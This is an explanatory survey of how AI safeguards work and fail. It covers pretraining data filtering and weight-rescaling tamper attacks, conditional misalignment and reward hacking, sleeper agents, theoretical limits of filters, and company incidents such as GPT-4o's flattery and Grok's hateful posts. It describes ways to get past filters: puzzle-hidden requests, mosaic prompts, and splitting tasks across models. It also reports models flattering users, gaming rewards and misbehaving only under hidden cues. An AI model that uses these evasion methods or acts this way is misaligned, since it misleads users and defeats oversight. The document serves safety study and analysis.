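Removing whole documents from the training data wastes harmless text and can miss dangerous passages in documents on other subjects. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to preserve related knowledge such as biology. Token filtering left their largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, about as good at predicting medical text as unfiltered models trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. For document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. Both methods became more effective as the models grew.

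Rathi and Radford found that, for medicine, their token-filtered models generalised better from refusal training than the unfiltered model did. This goes against the concern that filtering could weaken refusals because a model may need to know about a danger to refuse to help with it.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical documents out of the pretraining data. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents. Unlearning uses the same reversed training, but after pretraining. They measured how much medical text an attacker needed for fine-tuning before the model predicted such text as well as a model trained on unfiltered data.

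| Method, on models with about 1 billion parameters | Medical text needed to catch up | Compared with document filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 million tokens | 1× |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.15 million | 1.5× |
| Token filtering | 0.23 million | 2.2× |
| Document filtering with suppression during pretraining | 2.09 million | 20× |

Suppression benefited more from larger models, whereas RMU added little at any size. But two million tokens is about 0.01% of the model's pretraining data, so the extra work would be trivial for a determined attacker. The figures also can't be compared with the 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, because predicting medical text is a different test from answering questions about it, and a model can get better at prediction by picking up the style of the writing.

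### How long does ignorance last?

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* that a model without a piece of knowledge can still learn it quickly. Their simplest example is a model with one weight, a, that predicts y = a·x when the right answer is always y = x. With a = 0, the model outputs zero for everything, so its outputs reveal nothing about the answers, but the input still contains everything the model needs. The average error, ½(a − 1)², has a slope of −1 at a = 0, so a single training step of size 1 moves a to 1 and makes every prediction correct.

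They also attacked two of the *Deep Ignorance* models. Inside a language model, an attention layer multiplies two sets of weights, called queries and keys, to decide which earlier words matter. An attacker can multiply one set by a number and divide the other by it:

(8 × W_Q) · (W_K ÷ 8) = W_Q · W_K

The model's answers stay the same, but training now changes the two sets at different speeds. The researchers fine-tuned both models for 293 steps on 1,173 questions about hazardous biology and tested them on another 100 held-out questions.

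| Model | Accuracy on training questions | Accuracy on held-back questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Unfiltered, rescaled to learn slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, rescaled to learn quickly | 69.3% | 54.0% |

After rescaling, the filtered model matched the unfiltered one on the training questions and closed more than half of the gap on the held-back ones. Rosati and colleagues conclude that filtering may provide little or no resistance to tampering once an attacker takes this step, which needs no extra data or training.

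The experiment is too small to support that conclusion. It used three runs per model, and with 100 test questions the margin of error is several percentage points. The researchers did not apply the faster setting to the unfiltered model, which might have regained its lead. They also trained directly on test-style questions for 293 steps and did not repeat the 10,000-step attack on scientific text. They do show that the speed of relearning depends on details an attacker can easily change, so a developer can't treat one slow attack as a guarantee that others will be slow. They agree that filtering can still be useful.

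The disagreement is partly about whether the attacker already has the dangerous facts. Deeb and Roger ask whether someone without those facts can get them out of the model, while Rosati and colleagues ask how fast a model learns from someone who has them. Filtering offers much more protection against an attacker who lacks the facts than against one who has them.

### Knowledge and behaviour

Filtering training data has worked less well for removing bad behaviour than for removing knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues cite two studies in which models trained without toxic or harmful text were sometimes easier to attack after safety training than models trained on unfiltered data. They suggest that a filter can remove precise scientific knowledge because it comes from a small set of documents, but that tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to help with harm don't depend on precise facts,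 so there is no comparable set to remove.

*Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) found a similar problem in data for training agents. Researchers prompted a model to behave badly, used it to generate training examples, and removed the harmful actions from them. Agents trained on what remained still misbehaved. The tendency seemed to be spread through the rest of the data, perhaps in the model's choice of tools or the order in which it used them, but the study could not establish which.

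### Failures that training moves

A developer can also train bad behaviour out of a model in one setting and leave it in another. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) studied models that had learned a narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code without telling the user. Such models often start to behave badly on unrelated subjects too, for example by giving dangerous medical advice. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

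One proposed remedy is to mix the bad examples with good ones. When 90% of the training examples were insecure code and the rest were ordinary helpful conversations, GPT-4o gave bad answers to the standard test questions less than 0.4% of the time. When the researchers added an instruction to format the answer as code, the rate rose to 25.0%. For GPT-4.1, it rose from at most 2.1% to 43.3%. The questions still had nothing to do with programming, but the requested format resembled the insecure code in the training data.

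Training on good examples afterwards worked much better. After 10,000 of them, GPT-4o gave almost no bad answers to the standard questions, and the coding cue raised the rate only to 0.41%. In earlier work, GPT-4o trained only on insecure code gave bad answers 20% of the time on ordinary prompts and 65% of the time on prompts that brought coding to mind. The corrective training removed nearly all of the failure, but what remained appeared mostly on prompts with the coding cue, which a developer who didn't know about the insecure code would have had no reason to test.

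Dubiński and colleagues compare this with a larger case at Anthropic. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) gave safety training to models that had learned reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in a task's scoring instead of doing the task. The wider misbehaviour that had come with reward hacking disappeared in chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained in some tests where the model acted as an agent. The repair held mainly in chat-like settings because the safety training had used chat-like prompts.

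Anthropic's researchers had more success with inoculation prompting, in which the training instructions say that the bad behaviour is allowed. The idea is that if the behaviour is allowed, learning it shouldn't make the model misbehave more generally. This cut the wider misbehaviour by 75% to 90%, and Anthropic has begun using it to train Claude.

In the smaller experiments by Dubiński and colleagues, inoculation also moved some of the failure. They trained GPT-4.1 on examples that normally lead it to identify as Adolf Hitler when a prompt uses a certain format. Without inoculation, the model gave that name 31% of the time. Most inoculated models rarely or never did so under ordinary conditions, but nearly always did when the test included the training instruction. In some of them, an instruction to do the opposite also triggered the behaviour. The effect was weaker in two setups closer to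 Anthropic's. In another experiment, training GPT-4.1 on its own answers instead of another model's cut the rate of bad answers under the training instruction from 21.6% to 11.6%. For DeepSeek-V3.1, including written reasoning in the training data cut the rate from 18.4% to 3.1%.

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues deliberately trained models to misbehave when their input contained a trigger. The behaviour survived further training on good examples, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. The triggers that Dubiński and colleagues found are harder to anticipate because nobody planted them.

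Safety training can, however, carry over to settings it didn't cover. *SIGMA* (2026) describes a method that trains models only on single exchanges about ethical dilemmas. It reduced the average rate of harmful behaviour on a test of agents from 79.1% to 3.8%, with little increase in refusals of harmless requests. Training on a carefully selected set of safety examples reduced the rate only to 27.2%. In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026), researchers gave agents safety training and then trained them to be more helpful, and the safety gains lasted. They think this is because safe and helpful behaviour overlap for agents. Deleting the wrong file, for example, is both unsafe and unhelpful.

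These results are encouraging, but they don't rule out the problem Dubiński and colleagues found. A general test for agents would catch a hidden failure only if the test happened to include the cue that triggers it. Training can also shift a failure onto users with harmless requests, as it did when GPT-3.5 Turbo was trained to refuse past-tense requests.

### Copies that run without the wrapper

Only safeguards built into the weights can stay with a copy of the model that someone else controls, whether that person downloaded an open-weight model or stole a closed one. These safeguards include refusals, circuit breakers and gaps in the model's knowledge. Even a shallow refusal may stop someone who has no interest in tampering. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that many users lack the skill or motivation to remove safeguards, but it describes the few who are determined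 to do so as a greater concern.

Besides fine-tuning, those few can edit individual weights, remove parts of the network, steer its activations or merge the model with another. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) says that current safeguards typically fail against this range of methods, and that evaluators need to test a model before release by fine-tuning it to be harmful. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) knew of only one leading open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, with published results from such tests done before release.

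A developer can't take back an open release either. If it finds a flaw, it can publish a corrected version, but the old copies still work. The choice between a wrapper and a change to the weights therefore depends partly on whether the developer will still control the model when the repair fails.

| | Wrapper-level patch | Training after pretraining | Filtering before pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
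| Speed | Same day for a system prompt, weeks for a retrained classifier | A training run and a new round of safety tests | A new model from scratch |
| Reversibility | The developer can edit it or switch it off | The developer can restore old weights on its own servers but can't recall downloaded copies | Restoring the knowledge takes more training or a separate source of information |
| Side effects | Refusals of harmless requests, delays and running costs | Refusals of harmless requests, damage to other abilities, bad behaviour that only certain cues bring out | Weaker knowledge of neighbouring subjects |
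| Auditability | The developer can log every block and test each layer, though a classifier's reasons remain unclear | Nobody can read the repair in the weights, so testers must try many settings and attempt to undo it | The developer can inspect what it removed but must still test what the model learned from the rest |
| Survival outside the original product | None, if whoever runs the copy leaves the wrapper off | Goes with the weights, but a little fine-tuning often removes it | Goes with the weights and is harder to undo, but fails if the user supplies the information |

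## Are there harmful requests that no filter can recognise?

In theory, there are harmful requests that no filter can recognise. Researchers have proved that for some models and some rules, no filter can stop everything harmful without also blocking harmless text. The proofs rest on strong assumptions, and they don't establish how often a real filter will fail. The best-known proofs concern the meaning of a text, the computing power of the filter, and the behaviour that safety training leaves in the model.

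### Rules about meaning

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) separate rules about the form of a text from rules about its meaning in *LLM Censorship*. A filter can easily check an answer for words on a list. But whether code is malware depends on what it does when it runs. The researchers apply Rice's theorem (1953) to this problem. Under the theorem, no general method can tell from a program's text whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do.

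No filter can correctly determine, for every program, whether it would delete a user's files. If a filter could, it could also determine whether any program A finishes, by checking a new program that simulates A and deletes the files only if A finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can do this for every program.

Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) prove in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* that, if a model can produce any finite text, a perfect filter exists if and only if some algorithm can decide which texts the rule forbids. Without such an algorithm, any filter that blocks everything forbidden also blocks infinitely many permitted texts. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves a similar result for guardrails that screen programs before an AI agent runs them, and adds that no finite blacklist can cover all the dangerous ones.

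Real models stop at a length limit, so they have a finite number of possible answers. A perfect filter therefore exists in principle, as an enormous list, although no general procedure can produce the right list for every limit. Undecidability alone doesn't imply that errors are common either. Amer and colleagues show that, for any pattern of use, some filter blocks everything forbidden and almost nothing that people want. It passes the permitted texts in a finite set that covers nearly all use, and blocks everything else. There may be no known way to build that filter.

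A low average error rate is less reassuring when attackers choose the inputs. If a share *a* of uses are attacks, each attack succeeds with probability *s*, and each success does at least *L* of damage, then

expected loss per use ≥ a × s × L

If one use in a million is an attack, half of attacks succeed, and each success causes $10 million in damage, the expected loss is at least $5 per use, however well the filter handles ordinary requests. This bound holds even for rules that an algorithm can decide.

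A second result from Glukhov and colleagues does cover answers of limited length. A harmless-looking answer might be a forbidden one written in a code the user can decode. If the filter must block coded versions of forbidden texts but has no information about which codes the user has, it can only block everything or allow everything. This assumes that the model can apply any code the user asks for and that the filter checks only the answer. A filter that also checks the prompt, as Anthropic's exchange classifier does, may detect the request for a code. The researchers accept that their result doesn't cover such filters, though they expect the undecidability problem to remain.

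### Splitting a task into permitted parts

An attacker can also avoid making any forbidden request. Suppose a bakery's chatbot must not reveal the recipe for its best-selling cake. In separate conversations, a rival asks which ingredients the cake contains, citing an allergy, how much sugar and fat is in a slice, and how long a cake of that size usually takes to bake. The bakery wants customers to get answers to all these questions. The rival can combine the answers into something close to the recipe, but a filter that reads one conversation at a time would find nothing to block.

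Glukhov and colleagues call such requests mosaic prompts. They argue that defending against these prompts is usually futile, because the filter has no access to the other parts or the plan that connects them. But the attacker needs to know that plan. For example, any forbidden text can be assembled from single letters, but only by someone who already knows what it says. The danger therefore depends on how much of a task's difficulty lies in the parts rather than in putting them together.

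The parts of a harmful task can also go to different models. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) gave the difficult but harmless part of a task to a strong model and the easy but harmful part to a weak one. In one test, they asked for working code with a deliberate security flaw, in 300 variations. Claude 3 Opus never produced it alone, and Llama 2 70B did so at most about 3% of the time, even when it was given both parts of the split task. Together, the two models succeeded 43% of the time. The gain was much smaller for Mixtral 8x7B, which succeeded 25% of the time alone and 31% with Claude.

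These models are now old, and GPT-4 rather than security experts graded the code, so the exact rates matter less than the mechanism. Claude did only harmless work, so a better filter on its answers would have had nothing to block.

A test that looks for one forbidden answer will miss this kind of attack. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, instead measure how much the attacker learns over a whole series of questions:

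leak = p₂ × log(p₂ / p₁)

Here p₁ is the attacker's confidence in the correct answer beforehand, and p₂ is their confidence afterwards. With natural logarithms, a rise from 10% to 90% scores about 2. A rise from 0.1% to 0.9% scores about 0.02, because the attacker still doesn't know the answer.

The researchers tested this on biology questions that a guard model, Llama Guard 3, had flagged as unsafe. The guard screened every prompt and answer. With one attacking model, splitting the questions produced an average leakage of 0.95, compared with 0.43 for a standard automated jailbreak. It also triggered the guard less often, 0.34 times per attack instead of 1.15. On chemistry questions, the difference in leakage with the same attacking model was too small to distinguish from chance.

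They also prove that any defence that limits the leak makes the model less useful to harmless users, since they and attackers may need the same facts. For example, the bakery could protect its recipe by refusing some allergy questions.

Splitting a harmful request into parts seems to help attackers more in some subjects than in others. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) found a modest gain on questions about cyberattacks and a larger one on biology. In systems of agents, attackers can spread the parts over many messages, tools and other agents, according to *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026). Even a monitor that reads the whole history can miss a harmful aim, because nobody can list every such aim in advance. But an agent working through a split task typically does some smaller harm along the way, such as accessing credentials, and the monitor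 may catch that before the task is complete.

### A filter with less computing power than its model

A filter may also fail because it has less computing time than the model it protects. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, start from the fact that companies want filters to be cheap. If a company also trusted a filter as powerful as the model, it would have little reason not to use the filter in place of the model.

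The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, a cryptographic tool that hides a message until someone has done a set amount of computation. Making the puzzle is quick, but opening it is slow, and adding more computers doesn't speed it up. An attacker can hide a harmful request in a puzzle that the model has enough time to open but the filter doesn't. The filter has to decide whether to block the puzzle without knowing what it contains. If the filter lets it through, the model opens the puzzle and answers the request.

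A filter might try to reject anything that looks like a puzzle, so the proof also disguises the prompt as ordinary text. For every filter that runs much faster than the model,

P(filter accepts a disguised harmful prompt) ≈ P(filter accepts an ordinary prompt)

A filter that lets through 99% of ordinary prompts therefore lets through about 99% of the disguised ones.

The theorem shows that such a model exists, not that every model has this weakness. The researchers designed the model in the proof to look for hidden puzzles and open them. They concede that its behaviour may seem contrived, but argue that a filter imposed by an outsider who can't inspect the model has to work for any model. They add that attacks in cryptography have moved from theory to practice before. In 2016, thieves took more than $60 million from the Ethereum network through a flaw that had once seemed contrived.

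This defence is convincing for a regulator that must rely on a filter around a model it can't inspect. It is weaker for a company that filters its own model, because the company only needs to protect that model and can test which hidden instructions the model will follow. The title of Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) therefore overstates the theorem. The result also assumes that secure time-lock puzzles exist, which cryptographers believe but haven't proved.

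The conference version of the work, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026), adds a small experiment with real filters. Llama Guard 2 let through 34% of 1,097 known jailbreak prompts as written, and between 66% and 88% when the researchers disguised them, depending on the disguise. This fits the idea that a model can read things its filter can't. But the filter also missed a third of the undisguised prompts, so limited computing power can't be its only problem.

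A second theorem covers filters that read both the prompt and the answer, and it holds even if the filter has more computing power than the model. But it makes a much stronger assumption about harm, that only the outside world can reveal it, after far more computation than the filter can do. One of the paper's examples is a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly steering a company away from certain kinds of client. The theorem doesn't apply if a filter can easily recognise the harm in an answer, as it often can when the answer is a plain set of instructions.

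Ball and colleagues conclude that an AI system's intelligence can't be separated from its judgment. They are partly responding to Yoshua Bengio and others, who have proposed a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without pursuing goals and could serve as a guardrail for AI agents. Bengio's group accepts that the guardrail must be as intelligent as the agent it oversees. Ball's group asks why anyone would then use the untrusted agent. One possible answer is that a system built only to explain and predict can't do the agent's work, so an owner might need both. But paying for two equally powerful systems would remove most of the savings that make filters attractive.

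Similar limits apply to safety testing. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) uses cryptographic assumptions to construct models whose dangerous behaviour is hard to find from the outside, but cautions that this doesn't mean typical models behave that way.

### Behaviour that training makes rare

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, study the model itself instead of a filter. They treat it as a mixture of a well-behaved part and a badly behaved part:

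P = α × P_bad + (1 − α) × P_good

Here P is the probability the model gives to a text, and α is the weight of the bad part before anyone has written a prompt. Safety training makes α small. But the model also adjusts to what it reads, and a prompt that the bad part would be much more likely to write shifts the balance towards that part. If each sentence of the prompt favours the bad part by a factor of about e^β, then after n sentences

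odds of the bad part ≈ α / (1 − α) × e^(βn)

However small α is, a long enough prompt will outweigh it. The theorem gives a length that is always enough:

n = (log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4) / β

Behaviour is scored from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good), and ε is the largest allowed gap between the model's average score and the bad part's.

Because the length depends on the logarithm of α, making a behaviour much rarer adds little protection. The researchers' rough estimates for Llama models include a β of 5 and an α of about one in 66 million. With ε at 0.1, five sentences are enough, and training that made the behaviour a thousand times rarer would raise that to only six.

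This is an argument against relying on weight updates that suppress a behaviour without removing it, as refusal training usually does. System prompts don't solve the problem either. In the theorem, the attacker's prompt has to grow roughly in proportion to the system prompt, and in an experiment on Llama 2 13B, a system prompt delayed the failure by about one sentence. The researchers also found signs that safety training raises β, which would make the bad behaviour rarer but easier to single out, though they leave this as a conjecture.

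The theorem assumes that the bad part of the model keeps behaving badly whatever the prompt, and that it remains clearly different from the good part as the prompt gets longer. People often leave out these conditions and say that some prompt can bring out any behaviour with a non-zero probability. Nobody knows how well real models meet the conditions. The experiments had to use a model fine-tuned to behave badly as a stand-in for the bad part, and they tested attitudes such as agreeableness, not dangerous knowledge.

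The theorem also concerns only the score of the next sentence. A model could start to sound willing to help and still give useless instructions, particularly if developers had filtered the relevant facts out of its training data. The theorem doesn't cover filters around the model either. The prompts in the proof consist of text that the bad part would write, which an input filter might easily recognise.

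Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026) argue in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* that harmful answers may survive when training only makes them less likely and the filter has limited computing power. In their tests, the rate of harmful answers fell as filters did more work, then levelled off above zero. This is weak evidence that the rate can never reach zero, because they identified harmful answers by keywords. Keyword matching can count harmless answers as harmful, and those errors alone could keep the measured rate above zero.

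### What defenders can still do

A proof that an attack exists doesn't show how hard it is to find. Amer and colleagues make this point about their own theorem, and a filter can be imperfect in their sense and still take an attacker weeks to beat. This objection is weaker against the other two arguments. Disguised prompts take little effort to make if the model will decode them, and the prompts in Wolf's theorem may be only a few sentences long. For now, models may fail to follow complicated hidden instructions, but Glukhov and colleagues expected tools such as code interpreters to help them do so more reliably. A defence that depends on the model's mistakes could therefore weaken as models improve.

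Defenders can also check for harmful requests after the model has decoded them. A filter may be unable to solve the puzzle that hides a request, but if the model solves it and replies in plain language, an output filter can read the reply. If the attacker asks for a coded reply, a probe may still detect the request in the model's activations. The theorems about filters assume no access to the model's internals, so they don't rule out using a probe, and Ball and colleagues themselves conclude that safety requires such access.

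Probes are not guaranteed to work either. *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable* (2026) analyses small changes to a harmful input that make a model answer even though it still represents the request as harmful. A probe for harm could catch those cases. But the paper also cites evidence that some successful jailbreaks shift the model's activations towards those for harmless requests, and a probe could miss those jailbreaks.

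A stricter option is to refuse anything the filter can't read. This would stop many real encodings but also block harmless requests that involve unfamiliar languages, compressed data or unusual code. It wouldn't stop the prompts in Ball's first theorem, which look ordinary. At the extreme, a company could allow only inputs and outputs it had approved in advance, but Glukhov and colleagues say this would turn the model into a large lookup table. Amer and colleagues add that blocking more text isn't always safer, because the blocked text may include a warning or remedy that someone needs.

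For agents, developers can check actions instead of text. No filter can always tell from a program's text whether the program will ever make a payment, but a monitor that checks every action and can stop it only has to block the payment when the program attempts it. Amer and colleagues prove that such a monitor can be perfect if the developer can list the forbidden actions and the monitor misses none. This guarantee doesn't apply when the only action is giving someone a text and the harm lies in its meaning.

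## What happened when companies used prompts and filters on everyday faults?

Companies usually stopped the visible fault within hours or days. Prompting defences that fail against a determined attacker can still work here, because ordinary users aren't trying to get past them. But the patches did not remove the cause. Later results depended largely on whether the company also changed how it trained the model. OpenAI did so for ChatGPT's flattery, which then fell sharply. Google kept a temporary block in its Photos app for at least eight years. At xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, changes to the system prompt caused some of the worst behaviour.

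### A blocked word in Google Photos

Google released its Photos app in May 2015. The app labels the people, places and things in users' pictures to make the pictures searchable. A couple of months later Jacky Alciné, a Black software developer, found that it had labelled photos of him and a Black friend as "gorillas", a word long used as a racist insult. Google apologised, stopped the app from using the label and said it was working on longer-term fixes.

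The block filtered the output of an image classifier. It removed a word from the labels the app could show but did not change the classifier's ability to tell people from animals.

Journalists have tested the block twice. For WIRED's *When It Comes to Gorillas, Google Photos Remains Blind* (2018), reporters loaded 40,000 images into the app and got no results for "gorilla", "chimp", "chimpanzee" or "monkey". Google confirmed that it was blocking all four words. The app still found baboons, gibbons and orangutans, and capuchin monkeys if the search left out the word "monkey".

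By 2023 Google's block seemed to cover more primates. The New York Times' *Google’s Photo App Still Can’t Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple’s* (2023) describes a test with 44 images in which searches for baboons and orangutans also failed. Lemurs were the only primates Google Photos could find. A Google spokesman said the company had stopped the app from labelling anything as a monkey or ape because the benefit "does not outweigh the risk of harm". Apple's Photos app had the same gap, and Apple declined to explain it.

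The 2023 result may no longer hold, because Google began rolling out a new search system for Photos in September 2024 (Aspinall, 2024, *Improved search in Google Photos*). But Google still blocks some words in the app. Searches for "cannabis" and "marijuana" fail even for users in places where the drug is legal, according to Android Authority's *Google Photos won't let you search for your weed pictures* (2026).

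Two former Google employees told The New York Times that the original mistake came from too few photos of Black people in the training data. Blocking a word in one app could not correct that shortage. Years later, according to a person who worked at Google at the time, the company's Nest home-security camera mistook some Black people for animals during internal testing. Google fixed the camera before customers could use the feature.

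Google says it has since made its image collections more diverse. Users of Photos can't check whether this worked, because the block hides the classifier's output. The newspaper found that Google Lens, a separate tool that searches the web from a picture, didn't label a gorilla but returned other pictures of gorillas as visual matches. The software could apparently recognise the animal, but this doesn't establish how often it would still mislabel people.

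A block on one word also doesn't prevent similar mistakes under other words. PetaPixel's *Dear Apple Photos* (2025) describes how Apple's app confused the writer's late grandmother, who was Black, with his wife's late dog. This is one user's experience and gives no error rate. But Apple could hardly block "dog", since so many people search for pictures of their dogs.

### Flattery in GPT-4o

OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI edited the system prompt, which was the main remedy for only a day or two, until the company had restored the previous model.

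OpenAI traced the flattery to training. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. None of the tests OpenAI used to approve a launch measured flattery. Some expert testers had felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because its automated tests looked good and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it.

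In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised to change both its training methods and its system prompts. According to the company's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), system prompts affect a model's answers less than further training does.

For GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI scored sample answers for flattery and used the score as a reward signal in training. On a fixed set of conversations, the flattery score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main model. In early tests with real users, flattery became 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying ones. The figures from real users are more useful because a model trained to lower a score may do unusually well on a similar test.

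The comparison was with the latest GPT-4o, not the version OpenAI had withdrawn. OpenAI had ended the sudden increase in flattery by restoring the old weights and editing the prompt, but the model still flattered users a good deal, as it had before the increase. Retraining reduced this older flattery as well.

The commercial pressure behind the flattery remained. After users complained that GPT-5 felt too formal, OpenAI made it "warmer and friendlier", with small touches such as "Good question". OpenAI said internal tests had found no rise in flattery, according to the announcement quoted in *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a thread on its developer forum. The thread also contains a complaint that "Great question!" had started to appear in answers where it hadn't before. TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’* reports that some users thought the flattery was as bad as ever, but the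 reporter's own five tests did not support this.

### Grok's instructions

In May 2025, Grok, the xAI chatbot that replies to users' posts on the social network X, began including theories about a "white genocide" in South Africa in its answers. In a statement quoted by VentureBeat, xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt that directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Whoever made the change had bypassed the company's code review.

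xAI reversed the change, as Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports. On xAI's account, the fault lay in the wrapper itself, so editing the wrapper was the right repair and no retraining was necessary. The company also promised extra checks on employees and began publishing Grok's system prompts.

The next incident began with changes that xAI had approved. Czopek (2025) reports in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that over the 4 July weekend, the company told Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". According to Fortune (2025), xAI also told Grok in the new prompt to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased. Late on 7 July, a separate update accidentally restored some old instructions. Grok then posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler".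 The update was live for 16 hours before xAI took the chatbot offline.

xAI looked for the cause with ablations, which means removing parts of the prompt to see what changes. Its statement, reproduced in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), blamed three of the old instructions. One told Grok that it was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct. Another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and the third told it to reply like a human and be engaging. xAI concluded that these lines had led Grok to put engagement ahead of its values and to echo hateful posts in the same thread.

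None of the three lines was an instruction to write hate speech, and two read like ordinary style advice. Their effect depended on the posts Grok was answering, so someone who had read only the prompt could easily have missed the danger. xAI removed the old code and published the new prompt. Before that, outsiders did not have a complete record. Willison found that the line about offending people was missing from the prompt history xAI had published.

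xAI's newest model, Grok 4, had a different problem. When users asked for its opinion on subjects such as abortion or the war in Gaza, it often searched X for the views of Elon Musk, xAI's owner. According to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025), nothing in the prompt told it to. Willison's explanation was that the model knew who had built it and who owned the company, and inferred whose opinion mattered. xAI added a comment to the published prompt, saying that this was not the policy it wanted and that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works".

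On 15 July xAI announced a patch (Willison, 2025). The company added a line to the prompt instructing Grok to base its answers on its own analysis and not on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. The remedies in its statement were prompt changes and further monitoring.

The same announcement addressed another fault. Grok 4 has no surname, so when asked for one, it searched the web, found the viral "MechaHitler" posts from the week before and gave that as its answer. Removing the old instructions had stopped Grok from producing such posts, but the existing ones were still online. xAI told the model not to trust outside sources about its identity and to avoid searching for them. The company later added the words "even when asked", presumably because the first wording had left a gap.

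### Goblins

OpenAI found a milder fault in its next models and traced it to its cause. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT's answers rose by 175%, and "gremlin" by 52%. The models were using the creatures in metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains how this started and spread.

ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality, which users could select, produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. That is nearly 80 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT. Part of the difference came from the Nerdy system prompt, which asked for playful language. The rest came from a reward signal that OpenAI had used to train the personality. In 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI checked, this signal scored answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than answers to the same problem without those words.

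OpenAI had applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but during training, mentions of goblins also rose without the prompt, by nearly the same proportion. Some of the model's answers then became examples for later training, which reinforced the habit. The behaviour was harmless, but it spread beyond the setting in which the model learned it, as did the behaviour that models learned from insecure code in the experiments on conditional misalignment.

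In March 2026 OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality, and GPT-5.4 mentioned goblins less often. The company also removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. It mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never had a Nerdy option.

OpenAI therefore added a standing instruction to Codex, its coding agent. Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’* reports that the instruction also covered gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. OpenAI published a way for Codex users to switch the instruction off and "let the creatures run free", which would have been pointless if the prompt had removed the habit. A lasting fix had to wait for models trained on the corrected data, and OpenAI's account gives no figures for those models.

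### What a standing instruction can do

A trained habit makes certain words more likely, and an instruction in the prompt can make them less likely. The two compete each time the model writes. Take away the instruction and only the habit is left. How much of a fault remains therefore depends on how well the instruction works and how much of the model's use it covers:

remaining fault = c × (1 − e) + (1 − c)

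Here c is the share of use in which the instruction is present, and e is the proportion of the fault it prevents there. The formula assumes that the fault is equally common everywhere without the instruction. Suppose an instruction covers 80% of a model's use and prevents 90% of the fault there. Then 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.28, or 28%, of the fault would remain. Perfecting the wording would still leave 20%. Retraining that removed three quarters of the fault everywhere would leave 25%, so it would beat the original instruction despite working less well in the main product.

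The instruction can also affect more than its target. Anthropic found Claude Opus 4.7 too wordy and used training, prompts and product changes to shorten its answers. One line in the prompt for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, limited most final answers to 100 words and the text between actions to 25 words. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the line passed several weeks of internal testing before Anthropic released it on 16 April 2026. Users then reported worse results. Broader tests showed a 3% drop on one evaluation, and Anthropic removed the line on 20 April.

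Opus 4.7's wordiness had made it better at hard problems, so some of the text the patch cut had been useful. The older Opus 4.6, which was already less wordy, received the same instruction, and its score on the same evaluation also fell by 3%.

Standing instructions work best when the model lacks a fact and has no strong habit to overcome. Claude Opus 5's system prompt tells it about export controls and a suspension, both of which came after its training data ended. The passage Willison (2026) quotes also tells Claude to check for newer information when it can search. Retraining a model for each piece of news would make little sense. The main risk of relying on the prompt is that software using the model without it won't have the information.

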